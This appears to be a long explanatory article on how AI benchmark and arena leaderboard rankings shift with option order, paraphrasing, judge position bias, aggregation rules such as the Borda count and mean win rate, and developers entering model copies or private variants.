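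A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeats identical requests to AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. An evaluator should therefore check how often answers change when the prompt stays the same before attributing changes to reordering.

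### Shuffled answer options

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position, and counted a flip whenever a model didn't choose the same option throughout.

The guessing columns below are based on the earlier assumption that a model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, a blind guesser would pick the same option in all four rotations on only one question in 64.

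| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | Flips expected from guessing | ARC flips | Flips expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 23.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |

The figures are so close that most flips may occur on questions the model can't answer. The match doesn't prove this, because errors a model repeats in every order and correct answers it gives only in some orders could offset each other. The formula also fits less well when Llama reasons before answering. Llama's MMLU accuracy then rises to 65.6%, at which guessing would produce 45% flips, but Hanna and Feng measured 53%.

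Flips don't always affect the total score. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy varied little with the position of the right answer (a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points), so its flips nearly cancelled out. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from photos, found that shuffling changed scores on individual tasks by up to 6.9 points but overall accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

Other details of the set-up can matter more than option order. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice items in 26 set-ups that an honest evaluator could defend. In the reference set-up, the models answered 75% of items correctly on average. This falls to 60% when an item counts only if the model got it right in all six option orders. It falls to 40% when the model must be right in all four prompt formats, and to 31% when it must be right under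 all three scoring methods. Two of those methods compare the probabilities of the options instead of reading a written answer.

Four of the 12 models came first in at least one set-up, although two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three items. For the other two, changing the option labels from letters to digits moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b in all six option orders. Parupudi didn't separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, so some of these differences may come from formatting rather than knowledge.

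A fixed order can also help a model that has seen the benchmark. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher when the options were in their published order than when they were shuffled. The gain may come from exposure to that order or from the model's strong preference for certain positions.

Developers can design models so that option order cannot affect their output. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In its best method, tree attention, the model reads each option with the question, without seeing the other options. Adding tree attention to an already trained model lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, but training with it from the start did not lower accuracy on average.

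Scoring options separately has a drawback when an option refers to the others. When Hanna and Feng had models score each option alone, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points on the 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above". Invariance to option order also can't always be required for such questions, because moving "all of the above" to the top of the list can change its meaning.

### Left or right

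When an AI judge compares two models' answers, its choice often depends on which comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b chose a different answer when the order was reversed in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the answer shown second both times in 794 pairs and the answer shown first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second both times in 68 pairs and the first both times in 38.

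Most of these reversals probably concern close calls. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference answers on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, but on only 47–51% of the others, which is about chance. An evaluator therefore loses little information by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and treating contradictory verdicts as ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also queries its judges in both orders, which doubles the cost.

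People can have the same bias. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. When it added these votes to the leaderboards in May, Arena reported that they favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry fit, much as a football statistician allows for home advantage. On the Elo scale, the adjusted formula for these battles is

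$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{left}} - b)/400}},$$

where the fit estimates the left side's advantage $b$ together with the ratings. *DIAL* (2026), which corrects AI judges for position, traces such order terms back to a 1977 paper.

If each model appears equally often on both sides, the bias doesn't change which of two models wins more often, but it shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose one model is 100 points stronger and would win 64% of unbiased votes. With $b = 100$, it wins 76% of votes on the left and 50% on the right, an average of 63%. With $b = 400$, the average falls to 55%. Using a single value of $b$ assumes that all voters are equally biased, which would be a poor assumption for a panel of AI judges as different as those in *BayesJudge*.

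### Paraphrases

*FormInv* (ICML workshop, 2026) tested whether nine models could judge 50 theorems as true or false, each in about seven wordings. The models' accuracy ranged from 86.0% to 96.4%, but the share of theorems they got right in every wording ranged from 50% to 82%.

Differences in accuracy alone more than explain this wider spread. If a model's errors fell at random, its chance of getting all seven wordings right would be its accuracy to the seventh power, which is 35% for an accuracy of 86.0% and 77% for 96.4%. A more careful calculation, which randomly reassigns each model's errors to other items, predicts a spread of 40.3 points between the models, compared with the observed 32.0. On average, the models' rates of getting all seven wordings right were about 9 points higher than chance would predict, because their errors clustered on the same theorems.

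A second measure takes the theorems that a model gets right in the standard wording and gives the share it gets wrong in at least one paraphrase. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording, this share was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated sampling confirmed that Haiku was an outlier but couldn't distinguish most of the other models from each other. The abstract of *FormInv* on ICML's website calls this measure "largely orthogonal to accuracy", which is too strong because its correlation with accuracy is −0.57.

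The choice of paraphrases can decide which model ranks higher. When a rewording reversed a comparison, such as $0 \le \sqrt{x}$ for $\sqrt{x} \ge 0$, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 16.7% of items and GPT-4o on none. When it spelled out a definition, such as "has exactly two divisors" for "prime", Sonnet failed on 6% and GPT-4o on 10%. Sonnet would rank higher on a test made only of these two kinds of rewording if reversed comparisons made up less than 19% of it, and GPT-4o would rank higher otherwise. The groups are small, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

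The invariance requirement applies only to paraphrases that keep the meaning. Of 15 paraphrases that changed a theorem's connecting words, 7 were wrong, for example because they replaced "if" with "if and only if". *FormInv* finds such errors by flagging paraphrases that most models fail even though they pass the original. In MathCheck, another mathematics benchmark, this method flagged 4 of 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place. Deleting items that most models fail always hurts a model that passes them, so someone should check that the flagged paraphrases are wrong before removing them.

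Studies of other benchmarks also find that wording affects results. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change such as a typo or extra line breaks altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models score lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, though no single paraphrase systematically helps or hurts them.

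A model can be stable by giving equally poor answers every time. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) tested seven models on 19 science problems with changes such as reordered facts or a business setting. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, with almost the same score in 79.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B. But Hermes's answers were closer to the reference solutions, scoring 0.667 on average against Qwen's 0.514. *FormInv* avoids rewarding consistently poor answers by counting only correct ones.

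Rewording the judge's instructions can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used four models and 100 samples per task, and found that models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts on a question-answering task. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found much closer agreement when 12 prompts were used to rank six models by safety. The average rank correlation was 0.89, and the reversals were mostly among models in the middle of the ranking.

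### Average, worst case or spread

If users phrase their questions in many ways, the average over variants estimates how well a model will serve them. The worst case, which counts an item only if the model gets it right in every variant, suits systems where nobody checks the answers or where an attacker can choose the wording. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model X gets 80% of items right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, while model Y has an independent 85% chance of getting each wording of an item right. Y has the higher average, but X scores 80% in the worst case, while Y scores 72% with two wordings and 44% with five.

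A worst-case score means little without the number of variants tested, because each new wording can only lower it. Repeating a wording can change the average but not the worst case. Liu and colleagues found that the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. They tested as many orders as there were options, so the longer list also gave the model many more chances to fail.

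Parupudi recommends reporting a range of scores and comparing models only on items that both answer stably. On such items, neighbouring models on the leaderboard were almost exactly tied. But this comparison discards items that one model gets right in all 26 set-ups and the other gets right in only half, and such items are good evidence that the first model is better.

Reporting the best case would invite gaming. The embedding benchmark MTEB lets developers specify their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that choosing the best prompt for one model while the others keep their defaults noticeably changes that model's Borda rank. A developer could do this without meaning to cheat, by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

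For a general leaderboard, the most useful main score is the average over a fixed, published set of variants, reported with a measure of instability. Liu and colleagues define a suitable measure, the pairwise flip rate, which is the share of pairs of orders in which a model gives different answers. Testing additional random orders makes the estimate of this rate more precise without inflating it. But running every question in four orders takes four times the computation. An evaluator without the capacity for this can show each question once in a random order, which still gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy but doesn't measure how often the answers would change.

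## Which other models are on the list

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two models on a benchmark not depend on how other models did or on which other models are listed. If A and B have the same results in two versions of a leaderboard, they must appear in the same order in both, just as two runners who have finished a marathon don't swap places when a third crosses the line.

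The arithmetic mean meets this requirement, but the Borda count and mean win rate don't, because they score a model by how many others it beats.

### Two weaker siblings

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and B wins the third. B's developer then releases two smaller versions of B, which do slightly worse than B on every task but still beat A on the third.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Borda points, A and B only | Borda points, all four |
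|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 7 |
| B-medium | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | – | 4 |
| B-small | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | – | 1 |

With four models, first place on a task is worth three points, second place two and third place one. A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B takes the lead. Mean win rate gives the same order. A stays at 0.67, because it still beats every other model on two tasks and none on the third, while B rises from 0.33 to 0.78. A's and B's results haven't changed, so their mean scores are still 80 and 70.

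On a task where A beats B, each sibling gives both models one more point. On a task where B beats A, it gives a point to B only. If A leads by $g$ Borda points and B beats A on $b$ tasks, then $k$ siblings put B ahead when

$$bk > g.$$

In the example, $g$ and $b$ are both 1, so one sibling produces a tie and two put B ahead. The formula also holds when other models are on the list, as long as the siblings finish below B on every task and above A on every task where B beats A.

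Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found a real case at the top of HELM, which then ranked models by mean win rate over 16 groups of tests. The two leaders, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was on the list. Those models are now out of date, but developers still release models in several sizes, which is why Perlitz and colleagues expect such reversals. They add that a developer could exploit this ranking method by submitting many versions of its model, each with one extra mistake per test group.

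### When the other models do matter

The answers to some questions should depend on which other models are available. For example, if a buyer wants to know how often a model beats the others now on the market, its win rate should change when those models change.

Other models can also provide evidence about the size of a gap. If ten independently developed models score between A and B on a task, the gap is probably large for that task. This evidence is useful when the tasks have no common unit, and it is the best defence of the Borda count. But sibling models provide little of it, because they are trained similarly and tend to score just below the original. In the example, two models separate B from A on task 3 only because B's developer released three sizes instead of one.

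### Which leaderboards use these rules

HELM adopted mean win rate because its tests used different metrics, and averaging scores on different scales would have been hard to justify. Zhang and Hardt found the same rule in HEIM, a related suite for image generators, and in the BigCode leaderboard for programming models. In 2024 they classed MTEB, the embedding benchmark, as one that averages scores. According to Gordienko and colleagues, MTEB now uses the Borda count, so adding a model can change the order of the models already there.

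HELM's Capabilities leaderboard switched from mean win rate to mean scores in 2025. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* says HELM made the change because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small differences in test scores. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, also named the leader by mean score when it presented results for its Arabic leaderboard in December 2025.

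### How often the order changes

Gordienko and colleagues used HELM MMLU to test whether adding a model can change the order of the others. For each of the 57 subjects, they ordered the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, which is equivalent to a Borda count. When they added one more model, at least one pair of the original 15 changed order in 44 subjects.

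In high school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2. It was less accurate than all 15 others, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore lowered Claude's speed ranking by one place without changing GPT-3.5's, and Claude fell from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5.

The figure of 44 subjects makes the problem seem worse than it is, because a subject counted if even one of the 105 pairs formed by the fifteen models reversed. With only three metrics, many models also have nearly equal average ranks, so a small change can reverse their order.

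Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models on each of 11 leaderboards that use win rates, then searched the remaining models for the group whose addition would change this ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved half the maximum possible distance or more. But seven of the 11 leaderboards come from HEIM, which had 26 models. The top fifth there contains only five models, so half the maximum distance is two places.

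### Diversity and stability

If A beats B on every task, adding a new model can't reverse their order under the Borda count, because on each task A beats B and every model that B beats. A new model can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one task.

Zhang and Hardt measure this disagreement, which they call diversity. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ tasks, $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums, and $m$ the number of models. Diversity is then

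$$D = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with B's siblings, the rank sums are 6, 5, 8 and 11, so the diversity is 0.53.

On the 11 leaderboards with win rates, diversity had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of pairs that adding models could reverse. Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing results on some of these leaderboards, which may have weakened the correlation. On seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that the label noise described earlier could reverse. The most damaging noise reversed 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, and 11% on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16.

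They conclude that benchmarks must trade diversity against stability. The most stable benchmark would repeat one task many times, which would be of little use to anyone who cares about other tasks. But a designer can still prevent new models from causing reversals by ranking models on their arithmetic mean, because adding a model then can't change the order of the others, however much the tasks disagree.

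### Arrow's theorem

Like the Borda count, every other rule that uses only the tasks' rankings has a serious defect. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such rule can meet all five conditions in this table if there are at least three models and two tasks. Each rule in the last column violates just one condition.

| Condition | What it means for a benchmark | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
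| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings | Pairwise voting, restricted to cases without circles |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties but without circles | Pairwise voting in all cases |
| Weak Pareto | If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task always decides the order | Ranking by one chosen task |
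| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of them wins each task | Borda count |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the rule must rank each pair of models without regard to the others. If the rule also treats all tasks alike and all models alike, and responds to added support, then by May's theorem it must decide each pair by majority. Majorities can form a cycle, in which A beats B on most tasks, B beats C, and C beats A. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it doesn't assume that tasks count equally, so weighting them unequally doesn't solve the problem unless one task alone decides the ranking.

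The theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic mean, which uses the size of each score as well as the order. A mean always produces a complete ranking, ranks a model above any other that it beats on every task, and compares two models using only their own scores. But the mean avoids the theorem only if scores are comparable across tasks. If each task can have its own unit and zero point, the theorem applies again (see the section on normalisation).

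Arrow's theorem also doesn't show how often a rule fails, only that it fails for some combination of rankings. A particular benchmark may never produce such a combination. Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is an unreasonable demand for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways. They therefore look for patterns in the results that make pairwise voting safe.

### When majority ranking works

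Pairwise voting meets independence of irrelevant alternatives, since other models can't affect a vote between A and B. The cost is the risk of circles, such as this one among three models on HELM MMLU's formal logic questions:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Response time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
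| Answer length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found the circles in 51 subjects, mentioned earlier, by searching every combination of three metrics from a list of six, and they counted a subject if they found even one circle. They also tested 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 198,702 cases across all subjects. Pairwise voting gave a ranking without circles in 94% of these cases. Random rankings would give one in 67%.

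Single-peakedness prevents circles. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that, under every metric, results get worse with distance from that metric's best model on either side. The line might run from small models to large ones. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then always produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters, here metrics, is odd. With three models and three metrics, a circle requires each model to come last once, but the model in the middle of the line can't come last under any metric.

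On HELM's questions about human aging, each metric had a different winner. A newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The rankings are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and it beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

How often the pattern occurs depends heavily on the metrics:

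| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Majority ranking without circles |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The versions of accuracy differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow, so they rank models almost identically. Two of them can outvote time or length on almost every pair of models. The second row is therefore less encouraging than it looks, since its ranking is consistent mainly because it follows accuracy. Near-duplicate metrics can cause the same problem as copied items.

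The third row is the most meaningful test because its metrics measure different things. Its share of single-peaked cases is below the 46% expected from random rankings of the same sets of models. This makes sense if accurate models tend to be slow, because ranking by speed would then reverse many of the comparisons made by accuracy. Majority voting still worked in 81% of these cases, since single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for it to work.

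Single-peaked cases also become rarer as the list of models gets longer. With nine models and three metrics, 23% of cases were single-peaked and 80% had a consistent majority ranking. Many leaderboards list far more than nine models.

Majority voting produces a single winner more often than a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and running time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. Majority voting ranked all seven on 40 datasets, and one classifier beat all the others on 61. Small measurement errors can change the result. They also resampled the questions in HELM MMLU. In cases with a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every rival in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

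If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist: the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A user who cares most about accuracy can then choose the most accurate model in the group. This is sensible, but it makes the choice depend on the other models again. In the formal logic example, all three models are on the shortlist and GPT-4 is the most accurate, so this user chooses GPT-4. If Qwen1.5 is left out of the comparison, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two of the three metrics and is the only model on the shortlist.

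### Harder to rig with test data

The strongest argument for mean win rate concerns another kind of gaming, training on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on in this way to bring a model to first place. It assumes that the training raises the score on each chosen task to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged.

The calculation treats each listed model in turn as the one the developer wants to promote. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, had results for 4,507 models, and HELM MMLU had complete results for 22.

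| Aggregation rule | Median number of tasks needed, BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | Models needing at most 5 of the 24 | Models needing at most 10 of the 24 | Median number of subjects needed, MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 0.98% | 19.3% | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 1.04% | 15.5% | 23 |
| Pairwise voting | 12 | 0.33% | 6.2% | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 0.49% | 3.4% | 44.5 |

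A rough calculation explains the large gap between 13 and 22. Suppose a typical model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks and beats half of its rivals, while the leader scores 75% and beats 95%. Under the arithmetic mean, the typical model needs 24 × 25 = 600 more points in total to catch the leader. Training on a task adds 50 points, so 12 tasks are enough. Under mean win rate, its win rates must rise by a total of 24 × 0.45 = 10.8. Training on a task adds only 0.5, so it needs 22 tasks.

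A score of 100% is far above the leader's 75%, and under the arithmetic mean the difference offsets tasks where the model still trails. Under mean win rate, first place counts the same whatever the margin, and the leader already gets almost full marks on each task, so coming first on some tasks does little to offset trailing on others.

Under pairwise voting, a model that comes first on half of the tasks ties or beats every rival, so no model needs to come first on more than 12 of the 24 tasks, or 29 of the 57 subjects, to do this.

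Developers whose models are already close to first place have more reason to cheat, so those models may be a bigger worry than the typical one. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 15 models could reach first place by cheating on at most five tasks under pairwise voting, compared with 22 under mean win rate, so pairwise voting does slightly better by this measure. Mean win rate does better again when the limit is ten tasks.

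*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This does little to prevent rigging in practice, because standard software solved the cases in the study exactly. A developer willing to train on more tasks than necessary also wouldn't need the smallest set.

Mean win rate can resist training on test data and still be open to gaming through sibling models. Training on test data changes the entries in one model's row of the score matrix, whereas releasing siblings adds new rows. The study keeps the list of models fixed, so its figures don't measure the effect of siblings. Both results arise because a model earns credit only by beating other models. This limits the value of a perfect score, but it also lets a developer release more models to beat.

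The length of the list affects how many siblings a developer needs to overtake the leader. Suppose a model trails the leader by 0.01 in mean win rate. On a list of 22 models and 57 subjects, this is a gap of about 12 Borda points. If the model beats the leader on 20 subjects, one sibling is enough. With 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the gap is about 1,080 points. A model that beats the leader on 10 tasks would then need 109 siblings, which would be easier to notice.

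HELM's change to mean scores therefore solved one problem but made another worse. Based on the MMLU figures, a typical model would need to be trained on 16 subjects under mean scores, instead of 44 or 45. The change makes more sense for a leaderboard that often adds new models and keeps its questions private than for one whose questions are public.

An evaluator could also calculate win rates against a fixed panel of reference models. New entrants then couldn't change how the other models rank, and the gain from a perfect score would still be limited. But the choice of panel would determine how much each improvement counts, and the evaluator would need to replace the panel once the best models beat every model on it on most tasks.

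## Copies of a model on arena leaderboards

A leaderboard is invariant to copied models if adding an exact copy of a listed model does not change the order of the original models. Entering a model under two names does not make any model better or worse.

Arena leaderboards would meet this requirement if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right and every pair of models had unlimited votes. The win rates would then determine the gap between any two models, and the copy's results would agree with the strengths already fitted. Neither condition holds in practice. Because one number per model can't reproduce the win rates, adding a copy shifts every model's fitted strength. A copy also gives its maker another chance of a lucky score, because votes are limited.

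### Rock, paper and two pairs of scissors

Suppose three models behave like rock, paper and scissors. Each pair meets in ten battles, and the favourite wins nine. Every model then wins 10 of its 20 battles, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same strength. Someone then enters a copy of scissors, which does as well as the original against rock and paper and wins five of its ten battles against the original.

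| Model | Wins before the copy | Score before | Wins after the copy | Score after (Elo scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10 of 20 | 0 | 19 of 30 | +72 |
| Scissors (each pair) | 10 of 20 | 0 | 15 of 30 | 0 |
| Paper | 10 of 20 | 0 | 11 of 30 | −72 |

The extra copy of scissors raises rock's score because rock usually beats scissors, and it lowers paper's score because paper usually loses to scissors. The new scores imply that rock wins 70% of its battles with paper, although it still wins only 10%. As the number of scissors grows, the gap between rock and paper approaches 763 points. Scissors gain no points from their own copies, so rock's maker has the most to gain from entering them.

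Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule behind this example in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. When every pair meets equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by total wins. The Borda count would produce the same order, so arena rankings, like Borda rankings, depend on which other models are listed.

A copy can also distort ratings without a circle, because disagreement among voters is enough to make the Bradley–Terry model wrong. Suppose half the voters consider model A ten times as strong as B, and B ten times as strong as C, while the other half see no difference among the three. Each half follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Overall, A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%, so the formula predicts that A beats C in 85%. The true figure is 75%, so no single set of strengths fits all three win rates.

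Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit isn't robust to near-copies when voters differ. They study a different use of the fit, in which developers learn from people's votes which answers a language model should give. In their experiment, gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and stood in for three types of voter, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average score until Procaccia and colleagues added near-copies to the data, after which those that mentioned art scored highest. They built the example to show that the problem can occur, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem does occur.

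Their fix weights each alternative by the share of the space of possible alternatives that lies closer to it than to any other. Near-copies therefore split a region between them. In the game above, if the two pairs of scissors each had half the weight of rock or paper, all the models would tie again.

As with test items, someone has to choose how to measure similarity, which is harder for models whose weights are secret. The guarantee also assumes that the observed win rates equal the true ones, so it doesn't cover differences between them due to chance.

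### A second lottery ticket

Hays and colleagues study the opposite case, in which all voters share the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, but votes are limited. They find that a copy still has two effects.

One effect of entering copies has been called the lottery-ticket effect. Each copy collects its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and the maker benefits from whichever entry scores highest. If the standard error is 10 points, the higher-scoring of two identical entries will score about 6 points above its true strength on average. With five entries, the top score will be about 12 points too high, and with ten, about 15.

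A few points can change a model's rank near the top of the list. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the leading model on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place.

The other is the new-competitor effect, which arises because the copy also plays all the other models. Most of them lose a larger share of their battles if the copy is strong and a smaller share if it is weak. This changes the fitted scores, which may help or hurt the maker's original entry. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect on any model's chance of coming first becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

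Entering a copy of a model benefits its maker when the extra chance of coming first outweighs any harm from adding a competitor. Hays and colleagues prove that this happens on sufficiently large leaderboards if the model has a real chance of coming first on a list its maker cares about, and there is also a real chance that none of the maker's models will. Copying doesn't help if the model has no chance of coming first or if it is already certain to.

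There is no general limit on the gain. If $n$ makers have equally good models and one of them enters $k$ copies, that maker's chance of coming first is

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

With ten makers, this is 10% for a single entry and 53% for ten copies.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true strengths and simulated new votes. They added up to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the best place any of its entries reached. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy.

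The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The models that gained most had scores close to those of many others, while the best and worst models gained almost nothing.

### Two identical entries on the real leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models there. In March 2025 the team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

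Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, which the paper had left out although Arena had shared them. The current version of the paper includes the intervals, which are about 1030 to 1073 and 1046 to 1088. With intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more in about a quarter of such tests.

Arena is therefore right that the gap is ordinary noise. But a maker can exploit that noise by submitting copies of a model, because the higher entry still appears five places above the lower one.

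Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Private testing

The larger dispute concerned models that developers test on Arena under anonymous names before release. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta, all leading up to its Llama 4 release, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Developers could see the results and release only the best variant, while the other scores stayed private.

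Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any maker could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine variants since the start of 2025. In an earlier reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a maker releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the maker can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

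The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated model makers choosing the best of several variants, and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

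Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that differ substantially in quality.

Most of such a gain would be real, at least in the sense that voters prefer the chosen variant. Arena argues that helping makers find their best model is good. This is a fair defence of selecting for quality, but not of the part of the gain that comes from luck.

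New votes gradually remove that part. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the selection with 3,000 from after it, the expected bias falls by half. Using only the later votes would remove it immediately.

Developers with more variants on Arena also get more data. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not hold for people's votes.

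Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every variant's score and limit each maker to a fixed number of variants at a time, for example three. A maker could still get a high score by luck, but readers could at least see how many variants it had tested.

A model's entry on a leaderboard may also differ from the version that people can download. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policy.

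### Copies of someone else's model

The game with two pairs of scissors suggests that a developer could also raise a model's rank by adding copies of an opponent that it beats unusually often. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. The test used only stored data, so it didn't affect the live ranking.

For each target model, they searched for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added up to ten copies. The largest gain was from 19th to 4th place. Most gains were between one and seven places, with an average of 2.7.

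These figures may be too high for a real leaderboard. The copies reuse the original model's recorded battles, including those that the target won by luck. A search for the most helpful copy tends to pick models that the target was lucky against, so part of the gain would probably disappear if the copies received new votes.

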